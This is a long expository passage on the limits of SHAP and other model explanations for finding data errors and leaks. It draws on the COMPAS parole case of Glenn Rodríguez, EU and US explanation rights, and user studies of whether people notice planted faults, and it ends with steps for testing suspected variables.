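The size of a SHAP value does not show how much a wrong entry affects the prediction, because SHAP compares the recorded value with the average, not the true value. In the earlier rent model, suppose a flat of 70 square metres is recorded as 50, the average size. The flat's size then has a SHAP value of zero, but correcting the entry would raise the predicted rent by $400. Someone who checked only the variables with large contributions would miss this error.

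**An implausible effect.** Suppose instead that every recorded value is right, but she can't believe that her date of birth adds $5,000. She knows what she earns with a degree but not what she would have earned without one, so she has never observed her own treatment effect. A sister who left school at 18 is a different person with a different career, so her income is at best a rough guide.

The contribution of her date of birth is even harder to judge, because it concerns how the effect of a degree varies with age. To check it from experience, she would need to know her own income with and without a degree, and both incomes for an otherwise identical woman born in another year, but she knows only one of these four numbers.

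Her objection could still be useful. If her employer's pay scale gives graduates a fixed supplement of $12,000, she knows something about how a degree affects pay that the survey may not record. But the supplement is not the whole effect of the degree on her pay, because without the degree she might never have had the job. A surprising direction can also describe the data accurately, as it did for asthma in the pneumonia model.

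She may accept all the values and still find the explanation unhelpful because it compares her with everyone in the study. Suppose the model simply adds up the contributions, and she asks to be compared with women her own age whose fathers had the usual range of occupations. Their average effect is $20,000 + $5,000 − $1,500 = $23,500. Her estimate is $2,500 higher, all because of her father's occupation. Her date of birth now contributes nothing, although the model and her estimate are the same as before.

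The choice of average can reverse the sign of a feature's contribution. Suppose a lender's model adds one point for every $1,000 of income, and it turns down an applicant who earns $40,000. If the average applicant earns $38,000, income contributes +2 points compared with all applicants. If the average successful applicant earns $60,000, income contributes −20 points compared with successful applicants. The applicant might take the +2 for a mistake, because a refused applicant would normally want to be compared with successful applicants rather than with all of them.

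Bayes' rule shows how much stronger the wrong value is as evidence. The percentages in the table are invented, and each calculation starts from a 5 per cent chance of a relevant fault.

| What the reader notices | How often with a fault | How often without one | Chance of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expected variable is absent from the top list | 60% | 15% | 17% |
| A recorded value is wrong | 95% | 2% | 71% |
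| An effect seems implausible | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| The average seems unsuitable | 30% | 30% | 5% |

People rarely misremember a parent's job, so they raise few false alarms about recorded values. But they are often wrong about effects that nobody can observe, so they object to an effect almost as often when the model is sound as when it is faulty. Disliking the average is not evidence of a fault in the model or the data, though it may be a good reason to ask for a better explanation.

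This check is the most reliable of the three, but it is also the hardest to offer in a policy evaluation. Most of the people affected have no recorded values to check. The published Australian analysis covers a few thousand people, while a change in university funding would affect millions. Someone outside the sample could enter their own details and see an estimate, but could not find errors in the model's training data. Rehill and Biddle also had to blur the exact values in their published plots of individual cases to protect the survey's participants, so readers can see the contributions but cannot check the entries behind them.

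### Why a stable ranking does not make one person's explanation reliable

A developer might reply that the importance ranking has proved stable. In their study of student answers, Padi and colleagues compared rankings across data splits, random seeds and two ways of computing TreeSHAP. The rank correlations were between 0.989 and 1.000, where 1 means an identical order. Removing the top-ranked features and retraining the model also reduced its accuracy more than removing random features did.

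Even so, they describe their explanations for individual students as illustrations, not validated recommendations. They tested the ranking over hundreds of thousands of answers in one dataset and more than two million in the other.

Two models can have the same feature ranking but different attributions for every student. Suppose that recent accuracy adds 0.3 to Anna's prediction and subtracts 0.3 from Ben's, and that a retrained model does the reverse. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.3 in both models, so the feature keeps its rank, but a teacher would get opposite explanations for both students.

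A stable ranking would not rule out a data error either, because duplicate rows that are present in every training run can produce the same false ranking each time.

Individual estimates from a causal forest can also change with the size of the forest. Rehill and Biddle compared estimates from their 50,000-tree forest with those from smaller ones. With a single tree, an individual's estimate differed from the full forest's by 107 per cent on average, and the gap narrowed as the number of trees increased. Their SHAP plots explain a separate, smaller forest, so anyone checking a plot would be checking an explanation of a somewhat different estimate from the one in the main results.

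### The case of Glenn Rodríguez

*Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, describes how Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong input in his own assessment and showed that it mattered. He did this without any explanation from the software. At 16 he had taken part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later he was training service dogs and taking college classes, and he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction.

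In July 2016 the parole board turned him down. Its concerns included his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". COMPAS is a commercial system that calculates risk scores from a questionnaire and official records. Its maker, Northpointe, treated the weights of the inputs as a trade secret.

New York's version used two inputs to assess misconduct in prison, the official disciplinary record and the evaluator's answer to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked "yes". Rodríguez knew this did not fit his record, but he could not tell from his assessment whether the answer had affected his score.

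Rodríguez worked it out by comparing his results with those of other prisoners. One man had the same answers except for question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when a single "yes" was changed to "no" on reassessment. Rodríguez also noticed that some men who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no".

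This was better evidence than a SHAP value would have been. Suppose the score were linear, that changing the answer moved it by 7 points, and that 30 per cent of prisoners had a "yes". The SHAP value of a "yes" would be 7 × (1 − 0.3) = 4.9 points. Rodríguez needed to know how much the score would change if the evaluator corrected the answer, which is the full 7 points. Still, with a list of SHAP values he could probably have found question 19 without collecting other men's results.

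The inference has a gap, because the reassessment that lowered the score was another man's, and a model with interactions might have responded differently to Rodríguez's answers. Question 19 also asks for an opinion, so the answer is harder to prove wrong than a date of birth. But Rodríguez's clean record supported him, and a rehabilitation coordinator at the prison agreed in writing that the answer should change, adding that the original assessment should not go before the board again.

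Nobody carried out the reassessment, even after Rodríguez filed a formal grievance, and he returned to the parole board in January 2017 with the same high score. According to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, he could not explain to the board how the error had affected his score because he did not have the weights. The board granted him parole anyway. One commissioner noted how young he had been at the time of the crime and said he could still rebuild his life.

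It is hard to say how much the score mattered at the first hearing. The board named it as a concern, but Rodríguez was released six months later with the same score. The case does show that finding an error doesn't guarantee that someone will correct it. Rodríguez identified the input, demonstrated its likely effect and persuaded a member of staff, but the wrong answer stayed on his file.

### What people can now demand

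People in the European Union have a stronger legal basis for this kind of challenge. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives them rights over decisions that are made solely by automated processing and significantly affect them. A case about a mobile phone contract established what kind of explanation these rights include.

The operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later sent her a score and told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. According to the Austrian court, that information suggested her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

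In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

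The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Rodríguez got this kind of information from the other prisoners. Its advantage over SHAP values is that it does not depend on the choice of an average. A company could not reliably derive it from SHAP values, because Bilodeau and colleagues showed that these need not reveal how a prediction responds to a small change in the input. The company would have to change the input and run the model again.

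The ruling treats the accuracy of the data as a separate matter. Other parts of the GDPR let people check the personal data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected. The woman with the wrong entry for her father's occupation would rely on these rights. If she doubted the size of a contribution, she would need the right to an explanation, which she could use only if a fully automated decision had affected her. An evaluation that only informs a minister would not qualify.

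Companies can't avoid the duty just by invoking trade secrets. If they believe an explanation would reveal one, they have to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Northpointe would find it difficult to defend its blanket refusal to disclose its weights under that approach, although the Court's solution might still allow only a judge, and not the prisoner, to see them.

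Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to an explanation to some decisions that people make with the help of AI. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

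The right is already in force but has no practical effect yet. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the Act's amended timetable, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the rules that define high-risk systems will not apply to the systems in the annex until 2 December 2027. Amendments published in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In a presentation included in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission had already told national delegations what such a delay would mean for Article 86: until the definition applies, no system counts as high-risk, so no organization has to provide the explanation.

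A commentary on the AlgoSoc website argues that Article 86 may have limited impact even then, because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides a similar right. The second point seems too pessimistic. The GDPR right applies to decisions that are solely automated, whereas a parole board that reads a score and then deliberates makes its own decision, and Article 86 could cover such cases.

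In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle people to reasons when a lender refuses them credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) interprets this to mean that the reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones, so a lender cannot tick the closest box on a sample form if it does not describe what happened. The law firm note WBK's *CFPB Addresses Adverse Action Notices Resulting from AI Credit Models* adds that the Bureau made no exception for "black box" models. The Bureau has since archived the circular, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

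Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, anyone who makes an adverse decision based even partly on a consumer report must provide a notice. The duty extends to employers, landlords and insurers.

These notices are most useful for finding wrong records. An applicant who reads that the lender refused a loan because of a missed payment can say whether the payment was ever missed. A reason such as "insufficient income" is harder to use, because the applicant can't tell from it what income would have been enough. A lender that selects its reasons with SHAP also has to choose an average, and in the earlier example that choice determines whether income counts for or against the applicant. These American duties would not have helped Rodríguez, because they cover credit and consumer reports, not parole.

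### The human part of the decision

Rehill and Biddle have a more basic objection to using SHAP for accountability. The model only contributes to a decision that an official makes. SHAP values describe how the model reached its estimates, but they cannot show which of those values the official noticed, took as proof of cause and effect, or ignored.

In one of their hypothetical examples, an Australian vaccination campaign publishes material in English and several other languages, and a causal model estimates that it works for everyone except Vietnamese speakers. The SHAP value for language would be strongly negative for a Vietnamese speaker. One official might conclude that the translation was poor and pay for a better one. Another might conclude that the campaign was wasted on Vietnamese speakers and stop sending them anything. The model and the explanation would be identical in both cases,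 but only the second official would have treated the group unfairly.

A person who checked that explanation against their own beliefs might object that the negative value showed prejudice in the model, when it correctly reflected a failure in the service. Rehill and Biddle argue that it would be unjust if the model did not reveal such a difference, because the official could then do nothing about it.

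They also point out that the model may be largely irrelevant to the decision. If a minister read only a short linear summary of the causal forest, the forest could affect the policy only through that summary. Anyone holding the minister to account would need to understand the summary, and detailed SHAP values for the forest's 50,000 trees would be a distraction. The more detail officials take from a model, the more an outsider needs to know about it to question them.

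The objection doesn't apply equally to every check. Whether an entry is wrong doesn't depend on what the official thought of it, and SHAP values can help people decide which entries to examine. But the values cannot establish whether the error affected the decision. In Rodríguez's case, the parole board's own statement showed that the misconduct score had worried the board, which no analysis of COMPAS could have shown.

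Article 86 partly answers the objection, because it requires an account of the system's role in the procedure as well as the main elements of the decision. To give an honest account, officials would have to record what they relied on when they made the decision. An official who reconstructs the reasons afterwards has the same problem as an analyst who writes down expectations after seeing the ranking.

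## Whether people notice faults when shown explanations

People can miss a fault when shown an explanation because the fault leaves no visible trace in the attributions, or because they overlook the trace or explain it away. The hypertension model is an example of the second failure, since the blood-pressure drugs were near the top of its ranking. To separate the two failures, researchers plant a fault, check whether the explanation shows it, and then observe how people respond.

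### Data scientists with faulty census data

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment closest to an analyst's ordinary work. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about the problems they met most often, then built those problems into a task using American census data from 1994. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a glass-box model, and five used SHAP with a boosted-tree model.

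| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced age with the average, 38, for 10 per cent of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant columns | Included education in two codings | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into wide bands | 3 of 11 |
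| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work well today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model, given 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Nearly everyone could answer the question about outdated data from general knowledge, without studying an explanation. The first four problems were faults in the data, and participants noticed them in 11 of 44 chances, or 25 per cent. The test was also lenient. Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success, and each question pointed to the affected variable, which is help that an analyst reading a ranking of 30 variables at work doesn't get.

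The fault in the age column was visible because only high earners had received the value 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. One participant saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another tested the data and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But those tests used the same faulty column, so their agreement with SHAP was not evidence that the column was right.

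On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two instead relied on the tools too little, one after failing to work out how SHAP calculates its numbers.

When readers miss most visible faults, a better attribution method adds little. If 90 per cent of faults are visible in an explanation and readers notice a quarter of those, the check finds 22.5 per cent of all faults. Making every fault visible would raise that only to 25 per cent, whereas doubling the share that readers notice would raise it to 45 per cent.

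### A ranking with the names reversed

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and tools. About half saw the real explanations. For the other half, they rearranged the variable names so that the least influential variables appeared at the top and the most influential at the bottom. This produces both of Rehill and Biddle's warning signs, because variables that hardly matter come first and the expected ones are missing from the top.

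People who saw the reversed names were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they rated it just as ready for deployment as the other participants did, and they were no more likely to mention suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Across both versions, about two-thirds of participants gave the model a favourable deployment rating.

One person who saw reversed SHAP output argued that a college education, a full-time private job, a civilian spouse and being white all pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense". Most census variables have some plausible link with income, so a reader can find a reason for whichever ones rank highest. The knowledge-tracing researchers made a similar mistake when they based teaching advice on a data leak.

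Many participants also did not know what the numbers meant. The researchers asked them to describe the score axis of the global ranking. Only 1.9 per cent described it accurately, and another 1.9 per cent were partly right. About 48 per cent just repeated the axis title. The remaining 48 per cent misunderstood it, often thinking the scores were the model's predictions or people's actual incomes.

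Experience with machine learning helped somewhat. People who had used it for longer read the plots more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings, although this analysis was not planned in advance. Users of the glass-box model read their plots more accurately than SHAP users and lost more confidence in the model when the names were reversed.

The survey may exaggerate carelessness, because participants faced no consequences from the model and could not explore the data themselves. But the reversal was extreme, and a real fault would probably be harder to notice because it would usually move only one or two variables.

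### Coefficients that made an error harder to see

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at correcting it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same flats and predicted prices, but only some saw the model's coefficients.

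The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected this price less than people who saw only the prediction.

The coefficients could have alerted people to the problem, since few buyers would pay $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom flat. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants priced every flat before they saw the model, and showing the coefficients no longer made a difference. This fits the advice to write down expectations before looking at a ranking. However, participants could also see their own first guess when they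 made their final estimate, which may have helped by itself.

The fourth experiment tested the explanation more directly by showing some participants a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, without mentioning that the model was wrong. Among participants who didn't see the message, the coefficients again made people worse at correcting the price. Those who saw it moved further from the model's price, and the coefficients made no significant difference.

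The researchers had used the same coefficients to design the flat. They were looking for a weakness in the model, whereas the participants were trying to price flats. An analyst who reads a ranking to find faults is like the researchers. An official who wants an estimate of a policy's effect is more like the participants, and may do worse with a detailed explanation than with none.

### Planted backgrounds in photographs

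Many experiments with planted faults use images, for which an attribution is usually a heat map marking the parts that most influenced the prediction. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) began by testing, without human readers, 15 methods of producing such maps.

The researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using photographs in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then labelled 97 per cent of empty backgrounds with the matching animal, so it had learned to recognise the backgrounds. The researchers compared each method's maps with an ideal map that marked only the background, using a similarity index on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0.

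Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. A second, more lenient target weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this target, but it partly compares each method with itself. On either target, most of the maps highlighted the planted fault.

With wrong labels, by contrast, the attribution itself failed. The researchers swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images and retrained the network. For each mislabelled image, they compared the retrained network's map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, depending on the method, so even a careful reader would have had little evidence of the error.

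The researchers then recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, most of whom had some experience of machine learning. They acted as quality testers for a company that sells models that identify dog breeds. They saw photographs alongside the models' predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated each model's readiness for sale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for a sound model and for one that relied on planted backgrounds.

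| Heat-map method | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps worked better than the study's emphasis suggests. Adebayo and colleagues stress that participants were unsure about the faulty model and that some still recommended it. But with these two kinds of map, the rating fell by more than 1.5 points, even though the predicted breeds were probably correct because the test photographs also had the planted backgrounds. With integrated gradients, people rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one.

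No group worked without the maps, so it is uncertain how much of the fall came from them. People might have noticed without the maps that every beagle was standing in a canyon.

Participants firmly rejected the other three kinds of faulty model, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. One of these models was trained on completely random labels, a much cruder fault than 10 per cent of swapped labels. The study therefore does not show whether people could detect a small share of labelling errors.

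### Signals that people did not know to look for

An analyst rarely knows which fault to expect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied how much this matters. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, that class was children who had not reached puberty.

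A model counted as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes switched its prediction to the marked class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal. The researchers then scored four heat-map methods with the same similarity index as before.

| Measure | Which maps the researchers compared | Desirable score | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
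|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | High | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Unknown signal | The faulty and the sound model's maps of an image without the signal | Low | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm | The faulty and the sound model's maps of an image with the signal | Low | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

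The ranges cover all four methods and all three sets of images. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can add the tag to an image and check the map, which usually highlights it. The same test works poorly for a blurred background. The false-alarm scores are more worrying, because the maps of sound models often highlighted the tag too. In the dog photographs, the gradient maps of sound models matched the tag-only map slightly better (0.76) than those of faulty models (0.71), so a reader who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the model was sound or faulty.

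The unknown-signal scores are harder to interpret. One method, guided backpropagation, scored between 0.64 and 0.75 for the tag, so its maps looked much the same for faulty and sound models. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, most of which counts as weak similarity under the researchers' own rule, yet the paper concludes that the methods did not reveal unknown signals. That may well be right, because a practitioner normally has no sound model to compare with, and a difference between two maps does not reveal a hospital tag. But two sound models might also produce different maps, so these scores alone are weak evidence either way.

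A study with 200 participants tested the readers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some participants about possible misleading signals and did not tell the others. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none:

- A heat map, produced with SmoothGrad.
- Concept scores. Someone collects example images of a concept, such as a hospital tag, and the method measures how strongly the prediction depends on it.
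- The training images that had the most influence on the prediction.

They then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
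| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues judge the explanations by whether people rejected the faulty model. By that standard, every method failed when people did not know about the signals. When they did know, only concept scores succeeded, and only for visible signals.

Among people who had not been warned, those who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while those who saw no explanations rated the two equally. The explanations made people hesitate about the faulty model but did not lead them to reject it.

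Concept scores also produced the same one-point gap in both groups. People who knew about the signals rated the sound model lower too, so some of the apparent success reflects general caution. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support further conclusions. A warning without an explanation did not help, since participants who received one rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

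### Clinicians with biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked hospital clinicians to work through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's condition. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572 participants from hospitals in 13 American states.

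Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians two cases without AI to measure how accurate they were on their own. For six other cases, they randomly assigned the clinicians to see predictions either alone or with an explanation based on the patient's image. Some of the predictions came from models with a systematic bias. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that standard models made the clinicians more accurate and biased models made them less accurate.

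The explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Seeing these explanations did not help the clinicians recover their lost accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

The readers missed a clue that was in the explanation, but a highlighted patch of bone is hard to interpret. A clinician would have to realize that the model was probably treating low bone density as a sign of old age, and then ask why age should decide the diagnosis. A ranking of named variables would list age directly, but a busy doctor might still accept it, since age matters in many diseases.

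More recent evidence on heat maps is not much more encouraging. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans from 25 patients. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

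Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well people find faults, because when the model is usually right, there are few errors that a heat map could help them correct. People's opinions of heat maps are even weaker evidence. In another of the eight studies, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for clarity and trust, but the study did not test whether the clinicians could spot a faulty model.

### From images to tables

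Several of these failures depend on properties of images that tables do not share. A heat map shows which part of a picture affected the prediction, such as the background, but not whether its colour, texture or blur was responsible. A ranking gives the name of a column, and a name such as "do-not-resuscitate order" also lets a doctor work out roughly when someone recorded it.

The unknown-signal problem is also less severe in a table. Although the map has nothing to mark in an image without a hospital tag, a patient without a palliative-care code still has a value in that column, and that value lowers the predicted risk of death. The column would therefore appear in the explanation for every patient, so an analyst who looked only at patients without the code could still find the leak.

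Some false alarms are also easier to avoid with tabular data. Marginal SHAP gives no importance to a column that the model ignores, whereas the heat maps often highlighted a tag that a sound model did not use.

Of the image explanations, concept scores are the most like a feature ranking for a table, because each score has a name. This may be why they led people to reject the faulty model. However, someone has to think of the hospital tag before testing for it, whereas software ranks every column in a table automatically.

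Feature names do not help people notice faults when the names are uninformative, as with thousands of genes or a numerical summary of a text. They also help little when no single column looks suspicious. Only one of the 11 data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues noticed the three labels for federal employees, which required comparing categories within a column that looked normal.

Readers' failures to notice faults are much more likely than failures of the explanation itself to carry over from images to tables. The census data had named columns, yet people still accepted the jump in income at age 38 and approved a model whose feature ranking was reversed. An image study may therefore understate what a table's explanation can show without understating how well people respond to it.

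None of these experiments used a causal forest or planted a bad control, which would probably be harder to notice than a leak.

### Explanations that change what people believe

In Rehill and Biddle's third check, people compare an explanation with what they already believe. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), explanations also changed participants' existing beliefs. In the first study, 607 members of the public played investment games, and in the second, 153 property experts estimated the listing prices of real German flats. Some participants had no help, some saw only predictions, and others saw predictions with explanations. The explanations came from LIME in the first study and SHAP in the second.

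The researchers tracked how participants believed each feature was related to the outcome. Explanations led participants to revise these beliefs, but they showed confirmation bias, favouring information that fit what they already thought. Misconceptions could therefore persist and even grow. The revised beliefs also affected decisions in related tasks.

This weakens the check in two ways. Suppose an estate agent wrongly believes that ground-floor flats sell for more, and a data error has taught the model the same thing. The explanation matches the agent's belief, so the agent has no reason to look for the error and may become more confident in the belief. A colleague who knows better will see a conflict, but may dismiss the explanation without asking what caused the conflict. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule assumed that people would weigh such a conflict fairly.

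An analyst who has worked with a model for a year may have learned some expectations from its explanations, so a new ranking that matches those expectations is not independent evidence that the model is right. Notes written before the analyst first saw the model would be a better standard for judging the ranking.

### AI systems as readers

In Liu and Yang's test with stroke data, GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in nearly every run, a far higher rate than the data scientists achieved with the census data. The comparison is uneven because the model's instructions gave it the same help as the participants who knew about the misleading signals, and Liu and Yang did not test it without that help.

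Few people in the census survey voiced any suspicion, even about a reversed ranking, whereas GPT-6 Astra reported many problems in models with no planted fault. Someone still has to decide which of those problems are real, and a plausible written reason may make a false report harder to dismiss.

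## Tests that confirm or clear a suspected variable

An analyst should test a suspicion about a variable before deleting anything, whether a person or a language model raised it. The seven steps below are ordered roughly from least to most work, and the analyst can stop as soon as one of them confirms or clears the variable.

### 1. Find out when and how the variable was recorded

The analyst needs to know who enters the value, when they enter it, what they base it on and whether anyone can change it later. The answers may be in the data dictionary, but often someone has to ask the people who fill in the records. If the value is entered after the time of prediction, as the palliative-care code is, the variable is a leak and needs no further tests.

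It is best to decide which variables to suspect of leakage before fitting a model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues sorted their 39 survey variables into nested sets of decreasing leakage risk before fitting any models, so the models' accuracy could not influence which variables they suspected.

An early date does not clear a control variable, as the chess club showed.

### 2. Draw the causal graph and find the variable's place in it

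The graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects and should include unmeasured causes. The table gives the usual decision for an analyst estimating the total effect of a treatment.

| Place of the variable in the graph | Usual decision |
|---|---|
| It affects both the treatment and the outcome | Keep it, because it is a confounder |
| The treatment affects it, and it affects the outcome | Leave it out, because it is a mediator |
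| The treatment and the outcome, or separate causes of each, affect it | Leave it out, because it is a collider |
| It affects the treatment but has no other link with the outcome | Leave it out if an unmeasured confounder is likely |
| It affects only the outcome | Either choice is safe, and keeping it may make the estimate more precise |

A variable can fit two rows. If chess improved marks and also depended on both ambitious parents and a taste for puzzles, the estimate would be biased whether or not the analyst controlled for chess. The analyst would then have to measure one of the hidden causes, for example by asking parents about their ambitions.

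The graph is an assumption, so it cannot prove that a variable is harmless. But people can use it to narrow a vague disagreement to a question about a particular arrow, such as whether chess improves marks, and then investigate that question.

### 3. Compute the variable's AUC on its own

For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst can rank the cases by the suspected variable alone and calculate the AUC. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes an R package that checks biomedical data for leakage and flags any variable whose association score with the outcome reaches 0.90. An AUC of 0.90 is very high for one variable. If the variable is normally distributed with the same spread in both outcome groups, the group averages must be 1.8 standard deviations apart to produce it.

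A fixed cut-off misses weaker leaks, so it helps to compare the variable's AUC with those of the others in the same dataset. In the rebuilt tutoring-platform data of Padi and colleagues, four features have AUCs between 0.67 and 0.70, and the other nine are at 0.62 or below. A feature at 0.80 would deserve a closer look there, even though it is below the 0.90 cut-off.

A high AUC does not prove a leak, since some legitimate predictors are very good. A leak can have a low AUC if few patients have it, as with the brain-death code, which scored only 0.525. The test is also little help in finding bad controls, because their harm depends on their link with the treatment as well.

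### 4. Look at the raw values

The analyst should plot the column, count its missing values by outcome group and by year, and compare the number of rows before and after each merge. Identifiers meant to be unique should have no duplicates.

Counting missing answers by year matters because a survey can change. If Bin Tareaf and colleagues had dropped everyone with a missing answer, they would have lost 42.9 per cent of the 2022 respondents and 98.7 per cent of those from 2023. The difference arose because the survey had moved two questions into modules that were optional for states, which a ranking could not have revealed.

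Counting repeated rows can rule out a problem in one dataset and confirm it in another. Padi and colleagues found that only 303 of the roughly 2.6 million rows in their 2012 data shared a student, a time and a question with another row, and left them in. In the 2009 data, more than a third of the rows were repeats.

This step finds faulty records, but a correctly recorded variable can still be a bad control. An odd-looking value may also be real. For example, a spike in retirements at 65 may reflect pension rules.

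### 5. Group similar columns and rank the groups

Removing related features as a group prevents near-copies from masking each other's effect. Padi and colleagues sorted their 13 features into five themes, then removed each theme in turn, retrained the model and measured the loss in AUC. In the 2012 data, removing the two difficulty features lowered AUC by 0.056, and removing the four features about past performance lowered it by 0.044. Removing more features tends to lower AUC more, so they also divided each loss by the number of features removed, which gave 0.028 per feature for difficulty and 0.011 for past performance.

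The analyst should choose the groups in advance, based on what the columns mean and how they correlate. A wrong grouping contributed to Padi and colleagues' false finding about practice timing. A group's rank can't show which column in the group is causing the problem.

### 6. Remove the variable and retrain

To test a suspected variable in a predictive model, the analyst removes it, retrains the model and compares the accuracy. Both versions should use the same training and test splits, because different splits could also change the accuracy. Korkmaz recommends at least 20 paired repeats before relying on the statistical test.

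Removing features at random gives a baseline for comparison. In the 2012 data, removing the feature with the highest SHAP importance lowered the AUC from 0.777 to 0.733, while removing one random feature lowered it to 0.767 on average.

A fall in accuracy when a variable is removed shows that the model relied on it, but not that it should have been excluded. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues cut their 37 remaining variables to 15 that people could report without a clinician's involvement, the AUC fell by about another 0.02, but that does not show that the 22 removed variables were leaks.

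A small drop in performance after removing a variable doesn't prove that the variable is unimportant, either. If a dataset contains two copies of a leak, removing one changes nothing. In the 2009 data, removing the feature with the highest split gain (how much a feature's splits improve the fit) lowered the AUC only from 0.786 to 0.784. Removing a random feature lowered it more on average. The analyst should therefore remove near-copies together.

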